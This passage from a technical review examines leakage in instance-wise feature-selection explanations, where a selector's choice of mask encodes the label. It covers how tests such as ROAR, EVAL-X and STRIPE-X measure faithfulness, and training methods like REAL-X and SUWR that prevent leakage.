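| 0 | 0 | neither | nothing | 0 |

The selector keeps three of the eight values in the four rows and hides the other five, or 62.5%. The predictor receives a different input for each row, so it can learn to output the right label every time.

Consider the first row. Someone who knows only that x₁ = 1 has learned nothing about x₂, so

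p(y = 1 | x₁ = 1) = 0.5 and p(y = 2 | x₁ = 1) = 0.5.

Someone who also knows how this selector works can rule out the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, because there the selector would have kept x₂. Only the first row remains, so

p(y = 2 | x₁ = 1, and the selector kept only x₁) = 1.

The value of x₁ raised the probability of the correct label from 0.25 to 0.5, and the choice of mask raised it from 0.5 to 1. An explanation that lists only "x₁ = 1" attributes both increases to the value. In the last row the explanation is empty, so all the information comes from the mask.

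Oosterhuis and colleagues define two kinds of leakage by this comparison. Write S for the kept features and H for the hidden ones. A selector has no label leakage if, for every selection it can make,

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, and the selector chose S).

It has no feature leakage if

p(x_H | x_S) = p(x_H | x_S, and the selector chose S).

The selector in the example has both. In the first row, the mask raises the probability that x₂ = 1 from 0.5 to 1, and in every row the predictor could reconstruct both features exactly.

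A selector can have feature leakage without label leakage. Suppose that in Syn4 a selector correctly keeps X1, X2 and X11 when X11 is negative, but also adds X9 whenever X8 is positive. The mask then reveals the sign of X8, which has no effect on the label. Label leakage can't occur without feature leakage if the selector receives only the input, because the mask can then depend on the label only through the features.

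### The condition for having neither

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage exactly when the probability of each mask depends only on the values that the mask keeps. If two inputs agree on the features that mask s keeps, then

π(s | x) = π(s | x′).

If the selector is more likely to choose a mask for some values of the hidden features than for others, then by Bayes' rule, seeing that mask makes those values more probable. Otherwise, the choice reveals nothing about the hidden features.

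One violation is enough to prove that a selector leaks. In the two-bit example, the mask that keeps only x₁ has probability 1 when both bits are 1 and probability 0 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, even though x₁ is the same in both cases. Proving that a selector doesn't leak is harder, because it requires ruling out every such pair of inputs.

The correct selector for Syn4 passes this test even though it chooses different features for different cases, because its choice depends only on the sign of X11 and it always keeps X11. If it left X11 out of the mask, its choice of the other features would leak the sign of X11.

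Many intuitive rules for selecting features reveal information about the features they leave out. A selector that keeps only a patient's highest test result reveals that all the others are lower. Scoring each feature by its own value alone doesn't always prevent this. If the selector then normalizes the scores into probabilities that sum to one, as a softmax does, the probability of keeping one feature depends on the scores of all the others.

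Oosterhuis and colleagues found no existing method that met their condition and proposed SUWR, which does. The condition is strict, since a mask that slightly changes the odds of a label fails it just as L2X's one-pixel code does. A selector that fails may still give useful explanations, but users need to know how much of the prediction came from the mask.

### Encoding as conditional dependence

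Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem through the label alone. An explanation is encoding if, with more than zero probability, it has the following property: given the values of the selected features, the label still depends on whether the selector chose those features. In symbols,

p(y | x_S = a, and the selector chose S) ≠ p(y | x_S = a).

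Encoding in this sense is essentially label leakage. The definition does not cover feature leakage, so the Syn4 selector that adds X9 whenever X8 is positive would leak according to Oosterhuis and colleagues but would not be encoding. The narrower definition may be enough for a reader who only wants to know what the prediction was based on.

In one example, a model distinguishes bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. The selector reads the whole record and keeps the patient's height if pneumonia is likely, and the patient's hair colour if it isn't. The selected feature then predicts the diagnosis as accurately as the full record, although neither height nor hair colour is related to pneumonia.

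Encoding can occur even when the selected feature is relevant. In another example, three features a, b and c are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When c = 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and when c = 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. The selector keeps a in the first case and b in the second, but never c. If a = 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, because a is relevant only half the time. Knowing that the selector chose a raises this probability to 0.9, because the choice shows that c = 1. Listing a in the explanation is therefore correct, but it makes a look more informative than it is.

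Puli and colleagues call this second form marginal encoding, and it affects the switch feature in Syn4. They also describe selectors that first predict the label and then keep a feature whose value usually occurs with that label, such as the word "terrible" in a film review, even if the writer was describing something else. These explanations look more convincing than one that selects a patient's height, so the encoding is harder for people to spot.

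If an explanation isn't encoding, it must include any input that influenced the selection and adds information about the label. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". For example, a troponin result might determine whether a patient's explanation includes heart images or a chest X-ray. A non-encoding explanation would also include the troponin result. An encoding explanation could omit it, and a reader might then wrongly conclude that troponin was irrelevant, or not understand why two patients' explanations differ.

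An explanation can avoid encoding and still be uninformative. A selector that kept only hair colour for every patient would not be encoding, because a constant choice reveals nothing about the label, but its explanations would be useless. The values shown in a good explanation must also predict the label.

### Is InterpretCC exposed?

InterpretCC has the properties that make leakage possible. Its selector reads the whole input and trains together with the predictor, with a penalty on the features it keeps. If the mask sets hidden features to zero, the predictor can distinguish them from visible ones, except where the student's real values are also zero in every week. Two different masks are enough to encode a prediction of pass or fail, and the 45 course features allow 46 masks that keep at most one feature.

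The mask may also contain more information than whether each feature was selected. Swamy and colleagues describe its nonzero values as showing how important each feature is. If a feature were 1 for every student and the mask multiplied it by 0.73, the predictor would receive 0.73, a number that came entirely from the selector.

The randomness in the Gumbel-softmax trick is unlikely to prevent this, since INVASE also draws its masks at random and still learned to leave out X11. It is slightly more reassuring that InterpretCC kept four to five features per student, many more than the shortest code would need. But a small penalty gives the selector little incentive to find the shortest code, and an explanation that shows four relevant features can still omit a fifth without the reader noticing.

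Group routing limits leakage in one way, because each expert always receives the same group of features and no information about which other groups the selector chose. However, the choice of expert can still reveal the answer. If the selector sent likely failures to the proactivity expert and everyone else to the regularity expert, the first could learn to predict failure and the second to predict success, regardless of the feature values they receive.

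On the signal processing course, InterpretCC's experts were about 23% more accurate on the students routed to them than on students routed to other experts. One possible explanation is that each expert learned to interpret its features for the students to whom those features mattered most. Another is that each expert learned which outcome was more common among the students it received.

Swamy and colleagues do not test for leakage in the main text or appendices of the 2024 version, or mention it among the limitations. They do not cite Jethani and colleagues or the papers that introduced L2X and INVASE. The closest they come to testing for leakage is an experiment on synthetic data with 5,000 cases, 20 features and five clusters, each with its own known set of relevant features. They scored how closely each model's explanations matched these sets. Feature gating scored 94.8% and group routing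 89.5%, compared with 87.4% for a neural additive model.

These scores make an arbitrary code like L2X's unlikely on that dataset, because a selector using such a code would not match the relevant features so well. They are weak evidence against subtler leakage, because the known explanations list the features that matter within each cluster. A selector that picks those features scores well even if its choice also reveals the cluster to the predictor.

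No such list exists for the students, so nobody can check their explanations in the same way. A teacher could not detect leakage by looking at an explanation, because quiz speed and time on problems are plausible reasons for failing a course whether or not the selector used them as a signal. One way to test for leakage is to give the selected features to a predictor that was not trained with the selector, as EVAL-X does, and measure how much accuracy drops.

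## How faithfulness is measured

Researchers have no known correct explanations to compare against. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, if researchers knew what mattered to a model, they would not need to estimate it. Most tests therefore measure faithfulness indirectly, by hiding some features and checking how well a network can still predict. The main choice is which network makes these predictions: the original model, a new one trained on the altered inputs, or a new one trained on random subsets of features. Other tests use artificial data, whose designers know which features are relevant.

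### Hiding features and rerunning the model

The simplest test needs only a trained model, an input and an explanation. A program alters the features that the explanation lists, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. A large change suggests that the features mattered. The program can also alter the features that the explanation leaves out, which should hardly change the output.

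*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a collection of datasets and scores for comparing explanation methods, includes both versions. It calls them the prediction gap on important features, where higher is better, and the prediction gap on unimportant features, where lower is better. For a simple model of home equity loans, altering randomly chosen features changed the predicted probability by 0.039 on average, while altering the features LIME ranked highest changed it by 0.076.

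The weakness of this test is that an altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect with a network that correctly classified 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet, a large image dataset. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Missing information therefore accounts for at most about 13 of the 76 points lost, and the rest came from giving the network unfamiliar inputs.

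An effect this large can make a bad explanation look good. In an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative features first. Removing features in that order quickly reduced the original model's accuracy, as if the ranking were right. But models retrained after each removal lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone.

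Part of the early drop in this example may have been genuine, however, because the original model probably relied on features that Hooker and colleagues counted as uninformative. Every feature also contained a share of the same random noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative features to subtract that noise from the informative ones.

A predictor trained jointly with a selector has seen masked inputs in training, but it has also learned any code that the selector uses. If the model is rerun on the selected features alone, L2X's predictor would still be 96% accurate with its one pixel per digit, and the explanation would pass the test. Chen and colleagues instead gave the selected features to the original model, which was trained on complete inputs. That model hasn't learned the code, but Jethani and colleagues object that it again receives inputs unlike its training data.

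### Retraining on the altered data

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to deal with unfamiliar inputs:

1. For every training and test image, rank the pixels by the importance that the explanation method gives them.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

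A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting to average out chance differences. Several popular methods did no better than a random ranking, including integrated gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

ROAR has limitations even when nothing leaks. The explanation describes the original network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained one, which may use different features. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry explanations.

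Leakage is a more serious problem, because the retrained network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted this problem, and Jethani and colleagues make the same objection to retraining on the selected features. A new network trained on L2X's one-pixel images could learn which position goes with which digit, just as L2X's own predictor did.

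If a model is known to ignore some features, Hooker and colleagues advise hiding them before retraining so that the new network can't start using them. This is harmless when the model ignores the same features in every case, as a LASSO does. With instance-wise selection, this advice means applying the selector's masks to the training data, which puts the code contained in those masks into the data.

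Puli and colleagues prove that retraining on the leftover features can also give misleading scores. They analyse ROAR and a score based on FRESH, a method from text research that deletes the selected words instead of masking them. Both scores are best when a network trained on the unselected features does no better than guessing. In the earlier example with three bits, the label usually equals a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and the explanation lists a in the first case and b in the second, but never c. When c = 1, removing a leaves b and c, which don't help predict the label without a. Removing b when c = 0 has the same effect. The network can only guess, so the explanation gets the best possible score on both tests even though it always omits c.

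### EVAL-X trains on random masks

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X so that the network making the predictions cannot learn to infer the label from which features the selector chose. For each training case, a program independently hides each feature with probability one half, and the network learns to predict the label from the features that remain. Because the hiding doesn't depend on the input, the pattern of hidden features carries no information about the label, and the network has to learn from the values alone.

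With enough data and training, the network's output approaches p(y | x_S) for any set of features S. To test an explanation, the program gives this network the selected features and measures its accuracy. Jethani and colleagues did this for handwritten digits and for chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart:

| | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
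|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | at least 73.0% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |

REAL-X, whose predictor also trains on random masks, lost much less accuracy on the digits. On the X-rays, the three methods in the table did little better than random guessing under EVAL-X. L2X's 11.4% on the digits is about the accuracy of always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set. Nearly all of L2X's accuracy therefore came from its selector encoding the label in the choice of features.

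INVASE's drop is harder to interpret because it chose much the same pixels for every digit, and a constant choice can't encode the label. Some of the drop may come from a weakness in EVAL-X. Its training masks keep each of the 784 pixels with probability one half, so a mask keeps about 392 pixels and almost never fewer than 340. If an explanation keeps only a few dozen, the EVAL-X network has never trained on anything like it, which is the problem that retraining was supposed to solve. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset and found similar scores, but nobody could repeat that check for every subset of 784 pixels.

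Puli and colleagues describe an experiment on photographs of the retina in which explanations that kept only part of the image scored higher than the whole image. This made errors in the estimated probabilities obvious, because with exact probabilities the full input always gives the best expected score.

Subtle leakage may also produce only a small drop in AUC. INVASE left out the switch feature X11 about equally often on Syn4 and Syn6. Under EVAL-X, INVASE's AUC fell from 0.803 to 0.740 on Syn4, but only from 0.886 to 0.868 on Syn6. On real data, a tester could easily dismiss a difference of 0.018.

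### STRIPE-X adds a penalty for encoding

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards a test can meet. A test has weak detection if the explanations with the highest possible score never encode. It has strong detection if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every explanation that does. Under strong detection, a bad score can reveal encoding even when the best explanation is unknown.

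EVAL-X meets only the weak standard, as the three-bit example shows. The EVAL-X score here is the average logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so 0 is perfect and −0.69 is as good as guessing. The best explanation lists c together with whichever bit matters. The label then agrees with the relevant bit 90% of the time, and the score is

0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.33.

An explanation that lists only a or b, depending on c, still points to a bit that matches the label 90% of the time. But a = 1 alone gives the label 1 a probability of only 0.7. The score is therefore

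0.9 × log 0.7 + 0.1 × log 0.3 = −0.44.

This is worse than −0.33, so the encoding explanation does not get the highest score. However, it scores higher than two explanations that do not encode, always listing a (−0.61) and always listing c (−0.69).

This matters whenever someone limits the length of an explanation. If an explanation can include only one feature, it cannot score −0.33, and the explanation with the highest EVAL-X score is one that encodes. A selector trained to maximise EVAL-X under such a limit would learn to encode c without selecting it.

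STRIPE-X, the test that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × average of I(E_S; y | x_S).

E_S is 1 if the selector chose the set S for this case and 0 otherwise. I is the mutual information between E_S and the label when the values in S are already known. It is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. Suppose that a = 1 in the example. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 if the selector chose a, and with probability 0.5 if it didn't. Finding out which is the case reduces the uncertainty about the label by 0.10, in the same logarithmic units as the scores. Puli and colleagues set α to 20, which gives:

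| Explanation | EVAL-X | Mutual information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the relevant bit | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| The relevant bit without c | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

When two labels are equally common, an explanation that doesn't encode scores at least −0.69, because even useless selected values can't make a correct probability estimate worse than guessing. For a large enough α, every explanation that encodes scores below −0.69. In the example, any α above about 2.5 is enough.

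Strong detection leads STRIPE-X to rank "always c", which is useless for prediction on its own, above an explanation that names the relevant bit in every case. STRIPE-X is therefore better for detection than for deciding which explanation would help a reader most.

A tester can only estimate these quantities for real data, which requires an EVAL-X network for the label's probability and a second classifier for whether the selector chose S. The second classifier makes its estimate once from the selected values alone and once with the label added. If adding the label improves the estimate, the selection and the label are related beyond what the values show, so the explanation encodes.

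A large α also magnifies errors in these estimates. At α = 20, an error of 0.02 in the mutual information changes the score by 0.4. Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it separated explanations they already knew were encoding from ones they knew were not. A tester working with new data may have no such examples for choosing α.

They compared the tests on composite images made of two coloured patches and two animal pictures. The colour of one patch determined which picture was used for the label, and the label was whether that picture showed a dog. The ROAR score in the next table is the prediction error of a network trained on the unselected patches, so higher is better. Guessing gives an error of 0.69.

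| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the relevant picture | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same picture | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The relevant picture without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose content fits the predicted label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

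ROAR gave two of the three encoding explanations the same score as the best explanation. Only STRIPE-X scored all three below −0.69. However, the estimated mutual information for the relevant picture without the colour was only about 0.023, so with α = 10 that explanation would have scored about −0.64 and passed.

Puli and colleagues then applied STRIPE-X to explanations written by Llama 3, a 2024 language model. They wrote film reviews of the form "My day was [adjective] and the movie was [adjective]", followed either by "that is it" or by an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The second sentence is a switch feature because it determines which adjective describes the film. They asked the model to judge whether the reviewer liked the film and to select the words that mattered, including every word on which it based the selection.

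The explanations scored −2.78, far below the threshold. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that described the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective that was. For example, when a review called the day resplendent and the film hollow, the model selected "hollow". When the last sentence swapped the adjectives, it selected "resplendent". The selected word was correct each time, but the explanation didn't show that the last sentence mattered. The test covered one model and used reviews designed to include such a sentence, so the result doesn't show how often language models do this in ordinary text.

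### Artificial data with known answers

The simplest scores on artificial data such as Syn1 to Syn6 are the true positive rate and the false discovery rate. An arbitrary code like L2X's would score poorly on both.

These rates are less useful for detecting a missing switch feature. A selector for Syn4 that always selects the features in the correct formula but never selects X11 has a false discovery rate of zero and a true positive rate of about 73%, which a reader could mistake for the result of ordinary training error. In Jethani and colleagues' experiments on Syn4, BASE-X omitted X11 in most cases, yet its false discovery rate was only 1.3%, compared with 10.7% for REAL-X.

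OpenXAI includes a generator for more varied artificial data. It creates several well-separated clusters of cases, picks a random set of relevant features for each cluster and gives each relevant feature a weight. The label depends on the weighted sum. Agarwal and colleagues score explanations in several ways, all of which compare a ranked list of features with the correct one:

- **Feature agreement** is the share of the top features that the two lists have in common.
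- **Rank agreement** counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- **Sign agreement** counts it only if both lists give it the same direction, for or against the prediction.
- **Signed rank agreement** requires the same position and the same direction.
- **Rank correlation** and **pairwise rank agreement** compare the order of the features more generally.

If the correct top five are A, B, C, D and E, and an explanation lists B, A, C, D and F, feature agreement is 80% because four features match. Rank agreement is 40% because only C and D are in the correct positions.

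Swamy and colleagues tested InterpretCC on artificial data from this generator. They report the match with the correct pattern over all 20 features, which they call ground-truth alignment, as well as feature and rank agreement for the top five. All scores are percentages, and the figures after ± show the spread.

| Method | Ground-truth alignment | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
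| InterpretCC, feature gating | 94.84 ± 4.11 | 88 | 60 |
| InterpretCC, group routing | 89.51 ± 0.56 | 76 | 44 |
| Neural additive model | 87.39 ± 2.45 | 76 | 40 |
| Integrated gradients | 87.28 ± 1.72 | 92 | 56 |
| Self-explaining network, features | 85.83 ± 2.56 | 88 | 28 |
| LIME | 84.75 ± 1.83 | 64 | 44 |
| SHAP | 83.47 ± 1.03 | 52 | 36 |
| Self-explaining network, concepts | 65.19 ± 9.23 | 80 | 52 |

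Feature gating has the highest ground-truth alignment, but integrated gradients has the highest feature agreement. Swamy and colleagues report that the 95% confidence intervals all overlap, except that the concept version of the self-explaining network was significantly worse than feature gating on ground-truth alignment. We therefore can't conclude from these results that InterpretCC finds the relevant features better than integrated gradients or SHAP does.

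The agreement scores also seem to rest on very few comparisons. Each is a multiple of four percentage points, as averaging five lists of five features would produce. If Swamy and colleagues calculated them that way, the gap between 92% and 88% is one feature out of 25.

In the same table, Swamy and colleagues give InterpretCC a score of "always 100" for faithfulness to the model because of its design, without measuring it. They give the neural additive model and both self-explaining networks the same score, also without measurement.

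### Matching the data is not the same as matching the model

Ground-truth alignment does not reliably measure faithfulness, because it compares explanations with the process that generated the data, not with what the model uses. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with four features, A, B, C and D. The label depends only on A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model could therefore learn to predict the label from C and D with high accuracy. A faithful explanation of that model would list C and D and score zero, while an unfaithful one that listed A and B would get a perfect score.

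OpenXAI's generator avoids this by making the features within each cluster independent, so that C and D could not substitute for A and B. Agarwal and colleagues prove that an accurate model trained on such data will rely on the correct features. This guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and the models that Swamy and colleagues compared were not equally accurate. InterpretCC's group routing predicted 89.5% of the labels correctly, while the network that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients explained predicted 86.7%. If that network had learned the pattern less well, even a perfectly faithful explanation would have matched the data less closely. SHAP's low score could therefore reflect a flaw in the network, in SHAP or in both.

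Even when researchers know how a model works, the measured faithfulness of an explanation depends on what they count as the correct answer. For the home equity loans, Agarwal and colleagues used a logistic regression, whose coefficients anyone can read. Plain gradients, which are proportional to the coefficients, had a feature agreement of 100%, and LIME had 91%. SHAP had 19.5%, only slightly above the 14.9% for random features.

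SHAP may have described the model correctly. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If an applicant's income is average, its SHAP value is zero, however large its coefficient. Either measure could be faithful, but the coefficient shows how much the score would change if income changed, while the SHAP value shows how much this applicant's income moved the score away from the average.

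Puli and colleagues explain that EVAL-X and STRIPE-X can test explanations of either the data or the model, depending on which labels are used. With the labels recorded in the dataset, the tests show whether the selected features predict the actual outcomes. Students' recorded grades, for instance, can show whether quiz speed predicts failure, but not whether the network relied on quiz speed. To test an explanation of the model, the tester has to replace the recorded labels with ones drawn from the model's predictions.

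### Which tests researchers use

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications that propose automatic tests of explanations and sorted the tests into 41 groups. Tests in by far the largest group, proposed in 119 publications, compare explanations with known answers. Another 75 publications propose altering features according to their supposed importance and observing the model's output, while only 10 propose retraining a model. These figures count proposals, not how often researchers use each test. ROAR, a retraining test, is widely used according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*.

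*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, describes hiding features from a trained model as a widely used test, but considers the unfamiliar inputs this creates a major concern. For images, researchers also check whether the pixels marked as important belong to the main object and not the background. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) treats both tests as proxies for faithfulness and notes that other checks have found unfaithful explanations that did well on these tests.

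Many of the known answers in the largest group are the parts of an image or text that people marked as relevant. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that agreement with these marks tends to measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a model need not reason as people do. For instance, a faithful explanation of the wolf classifier that relied on snow would get a low score.

The field has no agreed standard for measuring faithfulness, and few tests come with a threshold for a good score. Many papers still rely on a few examples that look convincing. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several tests that measure different things and comparing each result with the score of a random explanation.

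## Training methods that stop the leak

Researchers have tried three ways to stop the selector from passing information to the predictor through the mask. REAL-X never trains the predictor on the selector's masks, so the predictor can't learn to decode them. In SUWR, the selector can read a feature only after deciding to keep it. Hide&Seek replaces hidden features with realistic values, so the predictor can't easily detect which ones are hidden.

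### REAL-X: a predictor that trains on random masks

For each batch of cases, Jethani and colleagues update the two networks separately:

1. The program hides each feature with probability one half, and the predictor learns to predict the label from the rest.
2. The selector draws its own masks for the same cases and learns to lower the prediction error plus the penalty. The predictor's weights do not change in this step.

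Random masks carry no information about the label, so a predictor trained on them learns to approximate p(y | x_S), as the network in EVAL-X does. If the selector keeps one particular pixel for every 3, that choice doesn't improve the prediction, because the predictor has received the same pixel with all ten digits and keeping it doesn't make a 3 more likely. In Syn4, a predictor that receives only X1 and X2 has to average over both formulas, so the selector must keep X11 to avoid the extra error. The predictor can also finish its training before the selector starts, which hardly changes the results. On Syn4, the AUC under EVAL-X was 0.778 instead of 0.774.

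REAL-X selected X11 in 100% of cases on Syn4 to Syn6, while L2X and INVASE often left it out. It also found 94% to 98% of all relevant features, more than either of the other two methods. On handwritten digits, its accuracy under EVAL-X was 86.7%, compared with 56.9% for BASE-X, the best of the jointly trained methods.

The digit comparison somewhat favours REAL-X, because EVAL-X's network trains in exactly the same way as REAL-X's predictor. REAL-X still scored seven points lower with EVAL-X than the 93.8% it scored with its own predictor. Both networks are meant to estimate the same probabilities, so the selector had probably learned to exploit errors specific to the predictor it trained with.

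One drawback of REAL-X is that it keeps more irrelevant features. Its false discovery rate was 10.7% on Syn4, against 1.3% for INVASE, and 2.6% on Syn6, against 1.1%. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the predictor handle random masks. The penalty probably contributed too, since λ on Syn4 was 0.05 for REAL-X and 0.2 for INVASE. REAL-X could hardly have used 0.2, because leaving out X11 raised the expected error by 0.14 in the earlier Syn4 example, so a selector that cannot leak will keep X11 there only if λ is below 0.14. Later experiments found even higher false discovery rates for REAL-X on Syn4: 15% in the tests of Ellinson and colleagues and 42% in those of Oosterhuis and colleagues.

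The other drawback is that the predictor, like the network in EVAL-X, trains mostly on masks that keep about half the features, although an explanation may keep far fewer. Ellinson and colleagues suspect that this is why REAL-X's predictions quickly get worse as the penalty rises.

Varying the share of hidden features during training should help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) describes a masked predictor trained this way. For each training case, the program draws a hiding probability between 0 and 1, then hides each feature with that probability. It also hides every feature in an extra 5% of cases and none in another 15%. With 784 pixels, about 4% of the masks would keep between 1 and 39 pixels, compared with practically none at a fixed hiding probability of one half. The predictor can safely receive the mask as an additional input because the training masks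 are random. Training takes longer, with twice the usual maximum number of epochs.

### How REAL-X can still leak

REAL-X's selector reads the whole input, so its choice can still depend on features that it hides. The earlier example of two fair bits, whose sum is the label, shows how this can happen even with a perfect predictor. When the predictor receives neither bit, it gives the labels 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. With λ at 0.5, the selector faces these losses:

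| | Keep neither bit | Keep one | Keep both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bits are equal (label 0 or 2) | 1.39 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| The bits differ (label 1) | 0.69 | 1.19 | 1.00 |

The selector therefore keeps both bits when they are equal and neither when they differ. The predictor's most likely label is then always right, although the selector keeps only one bit on average. Anyone who knows how the selector works can infer from an empty explanation that the label is 1. The predictor has not learned this and gives label 1 a probability of only 0.5, but its prediction of 1 is correct every time because the selector hides the bits only when the label is 1.

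Oosterhuis and colleagues found leakage in REAL-X experimentally. Each input was ten random bits grouped into five pairs. To get the label, they multiplied the two bits in each pair, added the products and squared the sum. Because there were only 1,024 possible inputs, they could use linear programming to approximate the lowest error that a selector can reach without leakage for any average number of kept features. L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all had lower errors than this, which is possible only with leakage.

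TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two bits. A selector that reads bits one at a time would need 7.5 bits on average, because the second bit of a pair doesn't matter if the first is 0. Each pair therefore requires one bit half the time and two bits otherwise.

Ellinson and colleagues nevertheless describe REAL-X as free of leakage. They judge it mainly by whether it keeps the switch feature, which it almost always does. Oosterhuis and colleagues set a stricter condition, under which the hidden values may not influence the choice of mask at all.

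### SUWR: deciding before looking

Oosterhuis and colleagues designed SUWR, short for "sequential unmasking without reversion", to meet that condition. All features start out hidden, and the selector works in steps:

1. It reads the features revealed so far and outputs a probability of stopping and a probability for each feature that is still hidden.
2. The program flips a weighted coin to decide whether to stop. If it stops, the predictor makes its prediction from the revealed features.
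3. Otherwise, the program draws one of the hidden features, or a small group of them, and reveals it. The selector can never hide it again.
4. The process returns to the first step and ends after at most T rounds.

For the patients with chest pain, SUWR could learn to reveal troponin first and then, depending on the result, the heart images or the chest X-ray.

The proof that SUWR doesn't leak follows from how the probability of a mask builds up. One way to end with features 1 and 2 is to reveal them in that order, which has the probability

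go(nothing) × pick₁(nothing) × go(x₁) × pick₂(x₁) × stop(x₁, x₂).

Here "go" is the probability of not stopping, and the brackets contain what the selector has read at that point. The total probability of the mask also includes the opposite order and any larger jumps the design allows. Every factor depends only on x₁ and x₂, which the final mask keeps. A third feature's value can't affect the mask's probability, because the selector never read it. This is the condition for having neither label leakage nor feature leakage. The argument requires the ban on hiding features again, because otherwise the selector could read a feature and then hide it, and the final mask could depend on a value that the explanation doesn't show.

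The guarantee applies to the selection procedure, so it holds no matter how badly the networks are trained. Training minimises the prediction error plus the penalty at every step, weighted by the probability of stopping there.

On the two fair bits, SUWR has to choose its first bit blindly. Suppose it reveals x₁ and finds a 1. The label is now 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only x₂ can settle which. The same happens after a 0, so perfect accuracy requires both bits in every case:

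| Selector | Bits kept on average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training with a code | 0.75 | 100% |
| REAL-X with a perfect predictor | 1 | 100% |
| SUWR, limited to one bit | 1 | 50% |
| SUWR, no limit | 2 | 100% |

The 50% accuracy is no better than always guessing 1 without reading the input, although a revealed bit rules out one of the three labels. A faithful explanation has to be longer in this example because one of two independent bits isn't enough to determine their sum. The shorter explanations in the first two rows must therefore be leaving something out.

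SUWR's blind first choice follows from the definition of leakage. Suppose a selector must keep exactly one of two features, and every combination of their values can occur. Without leakage, the probability of keeping feature 1 can depend only on x₁, and the probability of keeping feature 2 only on x₂. These probabilities must add up to 1 for every combination of values, which is possible only if both are constant. A selector limited to one feature must therefore use the same selection probabilities for every input, so selecting per case has no advantage over a fixed list.

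Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved in general, that SUWR can reproduce every selector without leakage if all combinations of feature values are possible. When some combinations are impossible, SUWR can include unnecessary features in the explanation. Suppose that in every instance, exactly one of three features is 1 and the others are 0. A selector can keep just the 1 without leaking, because that value determines the other two. SUWR may reveal a 0 first and then has to leave it in the explanation.

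### What SUWR achieves in practice

On the six synthetic functions, SUWR found at least 97% of the relevant features and always kept X11 where it mattered. Oosterhuis and colleagues report these figures for Syn4, averaged over five runs:

| | X11 kept | True positive rate | False discovery rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 56.5% | 79.2% | 34.7% | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 56% | 91% | 10.2% | 0.792 |
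| TabNet | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% | 0.789 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 0.748 |
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 0.810 |

A predictor that received exactly the right features scored 0.818, so SUWR lost very little accuracy by selecting features without leakage. Oosterhuis and colleagues think leakage gives the other methods more ways to overfit. That would explain why those methods did so well on the ten bits, where the training and test cases were the same, and less well here, where the test cases were new.

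A selector would get the false discovery rate of 20.0% if it always chose five features, including X11 and those in the right formula. Half the cases in Syn4 need only three features, so two of their five would be irrelevant. SUWR was limited to T = 5 steps in this experiment and seems to have used all five almost every time. That limit was the largest number of features that any case needs, which nobody would know for real data.

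On images of digits and clothing, SUWR kept only a small fraction of the pixels but came close to the accuracy of a network that reads them all. On the digits, its advantage over a fixed set of pixels almost disappeared once both methods kept more than thirty pixels. On the clothing, SUWR with six patches of nine pixels beat a fixed set of ten patches. REAL-X did worse than the fixed set on both datasets.

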